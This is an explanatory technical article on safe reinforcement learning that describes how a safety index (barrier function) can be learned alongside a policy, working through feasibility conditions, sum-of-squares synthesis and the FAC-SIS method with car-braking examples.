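# Learning a safety index together with the policy in reinforcement learning

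## What is a safety index, and why learn it during training?

A safety index is a function that assigns a number to every state of a system, such as each combination of a robot's position and speed. The number is low where the robot can stay safe and high where it cannot. A controller can then choose actions that keep the index low. Engineers usually write the index by hand, or compute it from the equations of motion, before the robot starts learning or acting. Since about 2021, some researchers have instead learned the index from data while the robot is still learning how to behave.

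In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives a probability distribution over the available actions in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ below 1. This objective does not account for safety. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a high reward by driving fast, which makes it more likely to hit something.

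### Limits on total cost and limits at every state

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost to the model, say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent must maximise its reward while keeping its expected total cost to at most a limit d. Suppose that a collision ends the run, that d is 0.05, and that we ignore discounting. A policy that crashes in one run out of twenty meets the limit, even if it always crashes from one starting position that comes up 5% of the time and never crashes from any other. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) attributes this problem to averaging over starting states. Some methods constrain a percentile of the cost instead of its mean, but they still average over whole trajectories, so particular states can remain unsafe.

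A statewise constraint requires the cost of every transition, not just the average cost, to stay below a threshold. Zhao and colleagues argue that many real constraints have this form. For example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is over a stable surface, and releasing earlier glasses safely does not make up for dropping this one. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) starts from the same per-step requirement, but the protection it describes is a bound on the expected cost at each state, which does not rule out every bad transition.

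If costs are never negative, setting d to zero does rule out collisions, at least on paper, because the expected total cost must then be zero. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) raise a problem with learning under this constraint in *Joint Synthesis of Safe Control Policies and Safety Certificates*, a set of workshop slides. They call the cost "posterior", meaning that the agent receives it only after the dangerous event. A car one second from a crash has so far incurred the same cost as a parked car. A safety index is meant to rise before the crash, while the agent can still act to prevent it.

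### The sets that an index describes

The safe set contains the states that the designer declares acceptable. For collision avoidance, these might be all states in which the distance d to the nearest obstacle is at least d_min. If we define φ0 = d_min − d, this safe set is the set of states where φ0 ≤ 0. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls φ0 the original safety index.

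A state is inevitably unsafe if the agent is still in the safe set but no sequence of actions will keep it there. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, describe two vehicles that are still an acceptable distance apart but are closing too fast to brake in time.

A better index φ gives these states high values. The states with φ ≤ 0 form its certified set, which should be forward invariant, meaning that an agent that starts inside it never leaves. If the certified set also lies within the safe set, that agent never collides. At each step, the agent must satisfy the safe action constraint, which requires φ at the next state to be below max{φ(state) − η, 0}. An agent inside the certified set must therefore stay inside, and an agent outside it must lower φ by more than η per step until it is back. Much of the difficulty of the subject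 lies in determining whether some action can always satisfy this constraint.

Control theorists often use a barrier function h = −φ for the same purpose, so h ≥ 0 means safe. Signs and terms vary between papers. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) uses h ≤ 0 for safe states. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) uses "allowable set" for the designer's set and "safe set" only for the certified one.

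### Why distance alone is a poor index

Two robots are each 1.5 metres from a post and must stay at least 1 metre away from it. One is moving towards the post at 0.1 metres per second and the other at 5. The original index is −0.5 for both, although the faster robot is in much greater danger of coming too close. The index also responds slowly to the robots' actions, because a motor's force changes speed first and distance only later.

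In control theory, the relative degree of a quantity measures this delay. It is the number of times one must differentiate the quantity with respect to time before the action appears in the formula. When the action is a force, distance has relative degree 2, because force does not appear in its first derivative, speed, but does appear in its second, acceleration.

The usual remedy is to add time derivatives to the index:

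φ = φ0 + k1·φ0' + … + kn·φ0⁽ⁿ⁾

For the robots, one derivative is enough, and φ0' is the closing speed. With k1 = 0.2 seconds, the slow robot scores −0.5 + 0.02 = −0.48 and the fast one scores −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5, so the index now separates them. The condition φ ≤ 0 also limits the closing speed to the spare distance divided by k1. The limit is 2.5 metres per second with half a metre to spare and 0.5 with ten centimetres. It falls to zero as the spare distance does, so a robot that stays within it never crosses the line. Whether the robot's motors can slow it down quickly enough depends on k1, which is why someone has to choose the coefficients with care.

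*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general rules for this choice. All roots of 1 + k1·s + … + kn·sⁿ = 0 must be negative real numbers, which prevents the system from overshooting the original limit. With one derivative the root is −1/k1, so any positive k1 works. The action must also appear when the highest derivative in the formula is differentiated once more. The designer may replace the leading φ0 with another function that defines the same safe set. For example, d_min² − d² is zero exactly where d_min − d is, but it has a different slope, so it weighs distance against speed differently. Ma and colleagues note that the agent must also be able to observe speed in practice, since otherwise its observations cannot fully describe how much danger it is in.

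### Where hand-designed certificates come from

The mathematics dates to 1942, when Mitio Nagumo published a paper in German on the solutions of differential equations. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) is an English version. By Nagumo's theorem, the system never leaves a set defined by h ≥ 0 with a smooth boundary if and only if h is not decreasing at any point of that boundary.

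Barrier certificates brought the idea to the verification of engineered systems in the 2000s. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, look for a function whose zero level separates the unsafe region from every trajectory that begins in a given starting set. Finding such a function proves safety. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* stresses that this avoids computing the set of states the system can reach, which is often the most computationally demanding part.

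These results concern systems without control inputs. A robot has inputs, so the question is whether some input keeps it safe. *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions* (Wieland and Allgöwer, 2007) extended the certificate to systems with inputs. According to Ames and colleagues, early versions required that some input keep h from decreasing. This is stricter than necessary, because a robot far from any obstacle may safely move closer to one. The modern definition requires only an input with h' ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This lets h fall quickly deep inside the set, but the allowed rate shrinks to zero at the boundary.

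The name "safety index" comes from a parallel line of work, the safe set algorithm that Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka published in 2014 for robots that work near people. Liu's group later developed a series of methods for constructing safety indices, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Overview* traces back to this algorithm. Liu also co-authored the joint-learning paper by Ma and colleagues. The two lines of work differ less than their terminology suggests. *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (Wei and Liu, 2019) fits both into one framework, in which every method keeps some energy function low.

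A good certificate is still hard to find. Ames and colleagues describe two ways to compute one in advance, both of which require known equations of motion. An engineer can choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as a swerve or hard braking, and let h(x) be the smallest safety margin the system would reach if it started the manoeuvre at x. This requires a model that predicts the whole manoeuvre, and the computation becomes harder as the number of state variables grows. Alternatively, an engineer can search among polynomials for a valid h, but the method they describe works only if the dynamics are also polynomial.

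### Training under a certificate fixed in advance

There is little reason to learn a barrier function when a designer can write down a good one. For example, *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training method from the California Institute of Technology, has the user specify the barrier function h and its gradient for each task. During training, a filter checks each action the policy proposes. If the action violates the barrier condition, the filter makes the smallest correction that restores the condition. The reward also includes a penalty that grows with the size of the violation and of the correction. The aim is a policy that doesn't need the filter after training.

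The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts. Policies trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 99.0% of layouts with the filter running and 92.7% without it. A policy trained with the filter alone succeeded in only 38.7% once the filter was removed, and seems to have come to depend on its corrections. A baseline trained with neither, using only the ordinary task reward and its deductions for hitting obstacles and walls, reached 51.4%. Training with the penalty alone gave 91.9%, so most of the benefit that remained without the filter came from the penalty. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is about what chance would produce in 1,000 trials, though the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6% when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion. They also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation,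 and it then avoided real obstacles and climbed stairs with 0.3-metre steps without a filter.

These are good results, but they depend on the designers' knowledge. For obstacle avoidance, h is the distance to the obstacle minus the two radii. This works because the designers use a simplified model of the robot whose input is velocity, so distance has relative degree 1. The same kind of index fails under force inputs. The lower-level control of the legs has to deliver the velocity, and choosing such a model takes insight into the particular machine. Yang and colleagues state that their method "assumes analytic barrier functions" and leave automated barrier discovery to future work.

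### When neither the index nor the policy exists yet

When the dynamics are unknown and nobody can write down a trustworthy φ, learning the index before the policy is difficult, because checking a candidate index requires a policy that lowers φ whenever possible. We check a candidate by looking for states where φ rises when it should fall. Without such a policy, we can't tell whether φ rose because no action could have lowered it, in which case the index is wrong, or because the policy chose a bad action, in which case the index may be fine.

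The policy can't be learned first, because it needs an index to learn from, and a bad index harms its training. If φ is low at an inevitably unsafe state, the policy doesn't learn to avoid that state. Training can also push the policy towards something impossible, if no action can reduce φ by the required amount.

Ma and colleagues call this situation a "paradox", since earlier work tended to assume one of the two to learn the other. Some studies learned certificates using a known controller or a model of the dynamics, while others learned policies under a certificate they assumed was valid. Ma and colleagues argue against learning the dynamics first and working from the learned model, because they consider learning a model much more complex than learning a policy. They don't test this claim, and other researchers have taken the model-based route. Their algorithm, FAC-SIS, improves the policy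 and the index together, using each as a rough and changing standard for the other.

### What "online" does and does not promise

Papers in this area call such learning online, meaning that the index changes during training. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that are safe after convergence, whose final policy satisfies the constraints, from methods that are safe during training, whose intermediate policies must all satisfy them too. Learning the index jointly with the policy does not by itself make a method safe during training, because the index may be badly wrong early on, and even an agent that follows it can crash.

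The usual methods for keeping an agent safe during training have requirements that joint learning tries to avoid. According to Zhao and colleagues, one family of methods restricts the agent to policies already known to be safe, often with a barrier function, which requires considerable prior knowledge of the environment. Another starts from a safe policy and explores further only as evidence accumulates, which makes exploration slow. Safety during training may hardly matter in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time. It matters a great deal for a drone learning in an unfamiliar building or a robot learning among people, and Kushwaha and Biron hold that most real-world applications require it.

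## What must a learned index satisfy to keep an agent safe?

Consider a car driving straight at a wall. Its state consists of the gap d to the wall, in metres, and the closing speed v, in metres per second. The car must keep a gap of at least 0.5 metres. It never drives faster than 1 metre per second, its brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second every second, and for now it can't reverse. Stopping from speed v takes v²/2 metres.

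At d = 0.8 and v = 1 the gap is legal. Stopping takes 0.5 metres, however, and only 0.3 metres remain before the limit, so this state is inevitably unsafe. The car can stop in time exactly when d ≥ 0.5 + v²/2. Most systems have no such simple formula, so suppose that the car instead relies on an index of the kind that FAC-SIS tunes:

φ = σ + 0.5 − d + k·v

The coefficient k sets the weight of speed relative to distance. The constant σ shifts the limit, and a positive σ adds a margin. We set σ = 0 unless stated otherwise. We also set η = 0 and, as in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace "below" with "at most" in the safe action constraint, so that the car may stop exactly at the limit. At each step, φ at the next state must then be at most max{φ(state), 0}.

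### Four conditions and a proof

The index keeps the agent safe if it meets four conditions:

1. Containment: the certified set, or the part of it that the agent uses, contains no unsafe state.
2. Start: the agent's starting states all lie in that set.
3. Feasibility: at every relevant state, some action within the limits of the motors and brakes meets the safe action constraint.
4. Compliance: the policy actually takes such an action.

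The proof is an induction over time steps. Suppose for now that the agent uses the whole certified set. The start condition gives φ ≤ 0 at step 0. Suppose that φ ≤ 0 at step t. Feasibility guarantees that some action meets the safe action constraint, and compliance ensures that the policy takes one. Since η is never negative, φ(state) − η is at most 0, so the constraint's bound, max{φ(state) − η, 0}, is 0 and φ ≤ 0 at step t + 1. The agent therefore stays in the certified set at every step, and containment ensures that it never reaches an unsafe state.

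This proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. If the outcome is partly random, the constraint must hold for every possible next state.

Compliance implies feasibility, because a policy can't take an action that doesn't exist. Listing them separately is still useful, because more training of the policy may fix a failure of compliance, but a failure of feasibility requires a different index.

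The car example shows what goes wrong without each condition. Suppose k = 1 and the car violates the start condition by starting at d = 0.8 and v = 1, where φ = 0.7. Even if it brakes as hard as possible and φ never rises, it stops only 0.3 metres from the wall. If compliance fails, a car at d = 1.5 and v = 1, where φ = 0, may not brake. Half a second later it is 1 metre from the wall, and after that it can no longer stop in time.

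Feasibility fails when k = 0, which makes the index measure distance alone. The state d = 0.8, v = 1 then has φ = −0.3 and counts as safe. But even under full braking, the car is still moving when it reaches the limit, and no action can then stop φ from rising above 0.

The constant index φ = −1 is the clearest example of a containment failure. It certifies every state, so every action meets the safe action constraint, even driving into the wall. An index of φ = 1 everywhere satisfies containment only because it certifies no states, and the start condition alone rules it out.

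### How k decides feasibility

The index φ changes at the rate v + k·a, where a is the car's acceleration. Under full braking a is −1, so the rate is v − k. With k = 0.5 and v = 1, φ rises at 0.5 per second even under full braking. A car at d = 1 and v = 1 has φ = 0, so no action can keep it in the certified set.

That car still doesn't breach the gap, because it needs 0.5 metres to stop and has exactly that. After half a second of braking, it is at d = 0.625 and v = 0.5, where φ = 0.125, and it returns to the certified set only when it comes to rest. So when an index is infeasible, the induction fails and safety has to be shown another way, but the agent is not necessarily in danger. At higher speeds, showing safety may be impossible. If the car could drive at 2 metres per second, the same index would certify d = 1.5 at that speed, but the car would need 2 metres to stop and would hit the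 wall.

With k = 1, the rate under full braking is v − 1, which is never positive at speeds up to 1, so the index is feasible for this car. In general, k must be at least the top speed divided by the braking limit. However, k = 1 allows the car to drive at top speed only when the gap is at least 1.5 metres, although 1 metre would be enough. Raising k further would forbid more states from which the car could stop.

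If the brakes had no limit, any positive k would work, since the car could always brake hard enough to make v + k·a negative. Liu and Tomizuka's original guarantee that a safe action exists assumes such unlimited control, as Zhao, He and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming*. Real limits can break the guarantee because the machine may be unable to perform the safe action.

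### A feasible index that lets the car breach the gap

With k still at 1 and σ set to −0.2, the index is φ = 0.3 − d + v. The constant σ doesn't affect how fast φ changes, so full braking still gives a rate of v − 1, and the index is as feasible as before.

At d = 0.5 and v = 0.2, the gap is legal and φ is 0, so the index certifies the state as safe. But the car needs another 0.02 metres to stop and has no room to spare, so it will breach the minimum gap whatever it does. The index also certifies a car parked 0.3 metres from the wall, which is already too close.

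Ma and colleagues use "valid" and "feasible" as synonyms. Their definition requires only that every state has an action that meets the safe action constraint, so the index with σ = −0.2 counts as valid. It is clearer to call such an index feasible and reserve "valid certificate" for one that meets all the safety conditions.

The difference affects a lemma that Ma and colleagues take from Liu and Tomizuka. According to the lemma, if an index is valid in their sense, some policy can keep the agent forever in the overlap of the certified set and the safe set. The state d = 0.5, v = 0.2 lies in that overlap, yet every action takes the car out of the safe set. Ma and colleagues write "below" where the example has "at most", but the lemma fails with either wording. If we let the car reverse, it can meet the stricter constraint too, but it still breaches the gap first.

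The lemma must be combined with the general rules for choosing an index, which the implicit safe set paper takes from Liu and Tomizuka. The bad index satisfies two of these rules, since its root is −1 and the action appears in the derivative of speed.

The index breaks the remaining rule, that the leading term must define the designer's safe set. Its leading term is 0.3 − d, so every gap of at least 0.3 metres counts as acceptable, while the designer's limit is 0.5 metres. Read literally, this rule would also forbid σ = +0.2, which only makes the car keep a larger distance. For safety, it is enough that the leading term is positive at every unsafe state.

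This matters for learning because Ma and colleagues let training adjust σ along with k and the exponent n, so training can reduce constraint violations by lowering σ without making the agent safer. Other methods build containment into the form of the network, so that no choice of weights can violate it.

### Using only part of the certified set

If the car can reverse, v can be negative, and containment fails even with σ = 0 and k = 1. A car at d = 0.4 that is backing away at 0.1 metres per second has φ = 0, so the certified set includes this state even though it is inside the forbidden gap. The usual remedy is to use only states that are in both the certified set and the safe set.

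The overlap satisfies containment by definition, but the induction now needs another step. The safe action constraint keeps φ ≤ 0 but doesn't limit the gap directly, so we need to show that a car with φ ≤ 0 can't cross the 0.5-metre limit from the legal side. At d = 0.5, φ ≤ 0 means that σ + k·v ≤ 0, or v ≤ −σ/k. If σ is 0 or more, a car at the limit is stationary or moving away. If σ = −0.2 and k = 1, it may still be approaching at up to 0.2 metres per second, which is the bad case above. The implicit safe set algorithm requires a positive σ, so at the limit the gap must be growing at a rate of at least σ/k.

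Chen, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space*, prove the general result for an index with any number of derivatives. They point out that Liu and Tomizuka's own proof relied on an assumption about unreachable states that nobody had justified. Their proof builds the index in stages. Starting from φ0, each stage adds a positive multiple of the previous stage's rate of change:

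φj = φj−1 + aj·φ'j−1

If φj ≤ 0 at all times, then the rate of change of φj−1 is 0 or less whenever φj−1 is 0 or more. So if φj−1 starts at or below 0, it stays there. The safe action constraint keeps the final stage, φn, at or below 0. Repeating the argument for each earlier stage shows that φ0, the designer's original limit, also stays at or below 0.

The argument works only if every stage starts at or below 0. With more than one derivative, the agent must therefore start in a smaller set than the overlap of the certified set and the safe set. With two derivatives, for example, an agent could start exactly at the limit, still moving toward the unsafe side but slowing so sharply that φ2 ≤ 0. It would be in both sets but would cross the limit a moment later.

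### An analytic rule for mobile robots

For a simple index, a designer can often check containment and the starting states directly from the formula. Feasibility is harder to check because it concerns infinitely many states. Liu's group has developed several ways to ensure feasibility before the agent starts acting, which differ mainly in how much information about the machine they require.

The implicit safe set algorithm needs the least. It handles robots that move in a plane among round obstacles, with the index

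φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k·d'

where d' is the rate at which the gap grows. Its authors looked for the state in which lowering φ is hardest. A stationary robot can stay still, and a robot moving away can keep its course. The worst case is a robot heading straight for an obstacle at top speed, and if it can brake hard enough to keep φ from rising, so can a robot in any other state. This gives the rule

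n·(σ + d_minⁿ + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min / v_max

where v_max is the top speed relative to the obstacle and a_min, a negative number, is the strongest deceleration.

With n = 1, the left side is 1/k, and the rule becomes k ≥ v_max/|a_min|, as for the car. The constant σ drops out, so this inequality alone does not rule out σ = −0.2, but the paper also requires all the parameters to be positive. With n = 2 and a very small σ, the car would need a k of about 4.24, and it could drive at top speed only with a gap of at least 2.1 metres.

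To apply the rule, the designer must know bounds on the robot's relative speed, acceleration and turning rate, but does not need the robot's equations of motion. The rule assumes that the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turning within those bounds in every state, that at most one obstacle is critical at a time, and that the controller reacts almost instantly.

A real controller acts at intervals, and the gap can shrink between one action and the next. For this case, the paper fixes n at 1 and requires σ to exceed the largest loss of gap in a single step. A robot that closes the gap at up to 1 metre per second and acts ten times per second needs σ above 0.1 metres. The robot is then either too far from the limit to cross it in one step, or close enough that the index already requires the gap to be growing. This version also uses a positive η, which forces φ down when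 the robot is outside the certified set. This requires a larger k. If φ must fall by 0.01 per step when the robot heads straight at an obstacle, a robot with the car's speed and braking limits needs k of at least 1.1 instead of 1.

The rule guarantees that a safe action exists, but the algorithm still has to find one, which requires a simulator that returns the next state for any state and action. When the policy proposes an action that breaks the constraint, the algorithm tries others in random directions from it, doubling the distance until one meets the constraint. It then narrows the interval to find an acceptable action close to the original. If this fails, it searches a grid of actions, making the grid finer until it finds a safe one. In Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots carry out tasks among obstacles, the agents had no safety violations, even during training, and earned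 95% ± 9% of the reward of leading safe-learning methods.

### Sum-of-squares programming

The analytic rule requires finding the worst state by hand, which becomes difficult for a robot arm with several joints. Zhao and colleagues turn the search into a problem for a numerical solver. They assume dynamics of the form x' = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the action, so the rate of change of φ is linear in each component of u. The best value for each component is then its minimum or maximum, depending on the sign of its coefficient. With m components there are up to 2ᵐ combinations of signs, and the method treats each separately.

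For each combination, it must show that no state exists where φ = 0 and even the best action fails to lower φ. In the car example with k = 1.5, if full braking failed to lower φ at some speed v, then v − 1.5 ≥ 0. The speed limit also gives 1 − v ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives −0.5 ≥ 0, which is a contradiction, so no such state exists.

The Positivstellensatz, a theorem in algebraic geometry, guarantees that a contradiction of this general kind exists whenever a set of polynomial conditions has no solution. Finding it may require multiplying the conditions by each other and by sums of squared polynomials, which are never negative. The solver searches for the multipliers and the coefficients of φ together. Zhao and colleagues allow only constant multipliers to keep the search manageable, so a failed search does not prove that no feasible index exists.

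The method requires the complete equations of motion, a fixed range for each input and a bounded state space. The equations must be polynomials or become polynomials after a substitution, such as replacing sin θ and cos θ with new variables a and b and adding the condition a² + b² = 1. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on robot arms and ground vehicles.

Checking only the states where φ = 0 makes a feasible index easier to find than checking the whole state space, which earlier sum-of-squares methods did. In continuous time, this smaller check is enough to keep an agent that starts in the certified set from leaving it, because the agent would have to pass through φ = 0 to leave. The check doesn't guarantee that an agent already outside the set will return.

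### Limits that depend on the state

Both the analytic rule and Zhao and colleagues' method assume that the limits on the robot's actions are the same in every state. That assumption can be wrong when engineers use a simplified model of a complicated machine. Chen and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot modeled as a unicycle, which can drive and turn. The robot can accelerate forward from a standstill but not at top speed.

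Their 2023 method therefore lets the range of each input vary with the state. It also requires every state where φ ≥ 0 to have an action that reduces φ at a rate greater than η, so that an agent outside the certified set returns to it in finite time. The designer must know the equations of motion and how the input limits depend on the state. Computation grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of constraints that define the state space.

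Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated unicycle with speeds between −1 and 1 that had to stay at least 1 unit from an obstacle. Over ten runs, the solver took about 25 seconds on average and returned k = 0.01 each time. The robot always reached the safe region and never violated the distance limit afterwards. But such a small k was enough only because the acceleration limits let the robot go from full speed forward to full speed backward in one 0.01-second step, so the results are little evidence of how the method would work on machines with weak brakes.

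### Re-tuning when the machine changes

A feasible index may stop being feasible when the system changes. For example, a delivery drone that picks up a package of unknown weight can no longer accelerate as it did before. In *Real-time Safety Index Adaptation for Parameter-varying Systems via Determinant Gradient Ascend*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) adjust the existing index instead of computing a new one. They write that the full computation can take more than 10 minutes for a unicycle. The 2023 paper reports 25 seconds, but even that would be too long for a drone in flight.

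The final check in the sum-of-squares method is that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Its entries depend on the coefficients of φ, the multipliers and the robot's physical parameters, so a change in those parameters can make the check fail. An equivalent check is that the matrix's principal minors, which are the determinants of certain submatrices, are all at least 0. The 2024 method finds the lowest principal minor, adjusts the coefficients and multipliers to raise it, and repeats this until none is negative. The designer can derive the update formulas in advance, so the robot only has to insert the current numbers.

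The method needs an index that was feasible for the original parameters, equations for how the parameters affect the motion, and direct measurements of the new parameter values. It also assumes that each change is small. Chen and colleagues do not address how the robot behaves during the adjustment, when it may have no action that meets the constraint.

Re-tuning can also undo the start condition. Suppose the road becomes wet and the car's braking limit falls from 1 to 0.8, so that k must rise from 1 to 1.25. A car at d = 1.6 and v = 1 had φ = −0.1 under the old index and has φ = 0.15 under the new one. It can still stop with almost half a metre to spare, but it is now outside the certified set, so the induction no longer covers it. Joint training changes the coefficients repeatedly while the agent is acting, so a state certified before an update may not be certified after it.

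## How are the index, the penalties and the policy trained together?

FAC-SIS starts from a rough guess at the index's coefficients and corrects them using the same recorded experience that trains the policy. Unlike the methods in the previous section, it needs neither a workable index in advance nor facts about the machine such as its braking limit. Ma and colleagues published the algorithm at the 2022 Learning for Dynamics and Control Conference. We first explain how the policy is trained with the index held fixed, then let the index change too.

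### Reward under a constraint at every state

Let g be the amount by which an action misses the safe action constraint:

g(s, a) = φ(s′) − max{φ(s) − η, 0}

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches by taking action a in state s. We call g the excess, and the action breaks the constraint when the excess is positive. Ma and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, so s and a determine s′, but the agent does not know the rule that connects them.

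With φ fixed, the problem is to

maximise E[v^π(s)] subject to g(s, π(s)) < 0 at every state s that can occur

where v^π(s) is the discounted reward that policy π collects from s onwards, and E averages over states. There is one constraint for each state, so a robot with continuous position and speed has infinitely many. Most constrained reinforcement learning algorithms can't handle this directly, because they expect a single limit on an average.

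### One penalty weight for each state

The usual way to train under a single constraint is to turn it into a penalty. The learner minimises the negative reward plus λ times the violation, where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training raises λ while the policy violates the constraint and lowers λ when the policy satisfies it with a margin.

A single λ penalises a violation equally in every state. *Feasible Actor-Critic*, an earlier paper with four of the same authors, shows the effect of this in an emergency-braking task. The car could decelerate at up to 5 m/s², and the reward favoured gentle braking. The researchers trained a policy with one multiplier on the average constraint, then started the car from each point of a 100-by-100 grid of distances and speeds. The starting points from which it avoided a collision poorly matched those from which braking in time was physically possible.

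*Feasible Actor-Critic* gives each state its own multiplier, λ(s). Because a table of multipliers would need infinitely many entries, a neural network, called the multiplier network, takes in a state and outputs its penalty weight. In principle, the penalties should be summed over all the states that can be made safe, but nobody knows in advance which states those are, so the method averages over the states sampled in training. This works because multiplying a constraint by the positive probability of its state doesn't change whether the constraint holds. But a state with zero probability drops out of the problem and gets no protection.

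Applied to the safe action constraint, this gives the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = E[−v^π(s) + λ(s)·g(s, π(s))]

Training looks for a saddle point of L, where the policy can't make L any smaller and the multipliers can't make it any larger.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* itself instead limited the expected discounted cost from each starting state. In two Safety Gym tasks, each dangerous step had a cost of 1, and the limit corresponded to danger in 10% of steps. Its policies exceeded 10% in 3 of 100 test episodes on one task and 8 of 100 on the other. Three methods that limit only the average cost exceeded it in 47 to 77 episodes out of 100. The safer policies earned less reward, 17.1 against 18.8 to 25.7 on the first task and 7.5 against 11.0 to 18.6 on the second.

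That loss of reward seems to conflict with a theorem in the same paper that the best reward under statewise constraints is at least as high as under the average constraint. If every starting state can be made safe, the theorem can hold only with equality. Any policy that meets the limit from each starting state also meets it on average, so the statewise constraints can't allow a higher reward.

The results support giving each state its own multiplier, but the cost limit is still a weak safety standard because an episode of 1,000 steps could include 100 dangerous ones and still count as acceptable. FAC-SIS keeps the multiplier network and replaces the long-run cost with the one-step excess g.

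### Where a multiplier settles and where it grows

The braking car shows what the multipliers do. Suppose that it is 0.7 metres from the wall and closing at 0.6 metres per second, with σ = 0, η = 0 and k = 1. Then φ = 0.4, and the safe action constraint requires that φ not rise. If the car brakes at b metres per second every second, φ changes at the rate 0.6 − b. Suppose also that braking costs b² in reward, and ignore everything after this one decision. Using the rate of change as the excess, the policy minimises

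b² + λ·(0.6 − b)

The minimum is at b = λ/2. With λ = 0, the car doesn't brake and the excess is 0.6. If each update raises λ by half the current excess, λ goes from 0 to 0.3, then to 0.525, and approaches 1.2, where the car brakes at 0.6 and the excess is zero. If λ overshot 1.2, the car would brake harder than necessary, the excess would be negative, and the next update would lower λ.

With k = 0.5, the rate becomes 0.6 − 0.5·b. The best braking is λ/4 until λ reaches 4, when the brakes reach their limit of 1. The excess then stays at 0.1, its minimum, so each further update adds 0.05 to λ, and λ grows without bound.

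This car can still stop in time, because it needs 0.18 metres and has 0.2. The multiplier therefore grows because of a fault in the index, which requires more braking than the car can deliver, not because the state is inevitably unsafe.

The general rule for states with a safe action is complementary slackness:

λ*(s)·g(s, π*(s)) = 0

where the stars mark the values at the optimum. Either the constraint has room to spare and its multiplier is zero, or the multiplier is positive and the policy meets the constraint exactly. Where every action has a positive excess, the multiplier's gradient is always positive and pushes it towards infinity. The rule relies on strong duality, which means that minimising over policies and maximising over multipliers give the same value in either order. *Feasible Actor-Critic* assumes this "for simplicity".

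The same paper also uses the multipliers to classify states. Zero indicates a state well inside the region that can be made safe, a moderate value indicates its boundary, and a very large value indicates a state that no policy can make safe. Because a computed multiplier cannot be infinite, the paper sets a cut-off for "very large" at the ratio of the average size of the reward gradient to that of the cost gradient, which was 2 in Safety Gym. In one episode, moving blocks closed in on the robot and its multiplier rose above 2. The robot turned around and waited. The multiplier fell once the blocks had moved away, and was zero by the time the robot was driving straight to its goal. The cut-off is a rule of thumb. One network also produces all the multipliers, so a change meant for one state shifts the multipliers of neighbouring states.

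### A loss for the index

So far φ has been fixed. To improve it, Ma and colleagues need a number that shows how far an index is from being feasible. They use

J(φ) = E[max{g(s, π*(s)), 0}]

where π* is the best policy under the current index. If π* meets the constraint at every sampled state, J is zero. Otherwise J is the average size of the violations. Taking only the positive part matters, because room to spare in one state would otherwise cancel a violation in another. In the example above, the car's state adds 0.1 to the average when k = 0.5 and nothing once k reaches 0.6.

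J measures feasibility and nothing else. The constant index φ = −1, which certifies every state, has a loss of zero.

The definition is also unclear when φ is infeasible, because no policy then meets all the constraints and it isn't obvious which one is "best". In their workshop slides, Ma and colleagues take the smallest average violation that any policy could achieve, which depends only on the index and the sampled states. The paper instead uses the policy that solves the constrained reward problem. If the multipliers have an upper limit, that policy may have a larger violation in return for more reward. In the example with k = 0.5, if λ can't exceed 3, the car brakes at only 0.75 and the excess is 0.225, although full braking would reduce it to 0.1. With a limit of 4 or more, the two definitions agree for this car.

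### Does one objective serve all three?

There are now two optimisation problems, one for the policy and its multipliers and one for the index. Other researchers had combined such losses in a sum with chosen weights or alternated between them. Ma and colleagues consider these approaches intuitive but lacking in theory, and they try to show that the Lagrangian already contains J.

The argument, their Lemma 6, limits every multiplier to a maximum λ_max, which must be larger than any multiplier at a state with a safe action. At the optimum, each state then falls into one of two groups:

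- If the state has a safe action, complementary slackness makes λ*(s)·g zero. The excess isn't positive, so the state adds nothing to J either.
- If the state has no safe action, its multiplier rises until it reaches λ_max. The excess is positive, so the state contributes λ_max·g to the Lagrangian and g to J.

Averaging over all the states gives

L(π*, λ*, φ) = λ_max·J(φ) + Δ, with Δ = E[−v^π*(s)]

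Ma and colleagues treat Δ as a constant that doesn't depend on φ. Their Theorem 7 then follows, because adding a constant to a function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change where its minimum is. The coefficients that minimise the Lagrangian therefore also minimise J.

The equation holds if the optimum exists, but Δ is not a constant. The appendix justifies treating it as one on the grounds that −v^π does not involve φ, which is true for any fixed policy. But π* is the best policy under the constraint that φ imposes, so changing φ generally changes π* and its reward.

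With k = 1, the car must brake at 0.6, which lowers the reward by 0.36. With k = 2, it only has to brake at 0.3, which lowers the reward by 0.09. Both indices are feasible at this state and J is zero for both, but the Lagrangian is lower for k = 2. Minimising the Lagrangian therefore minimises J and also favours feasible indices that allow a higher reward.

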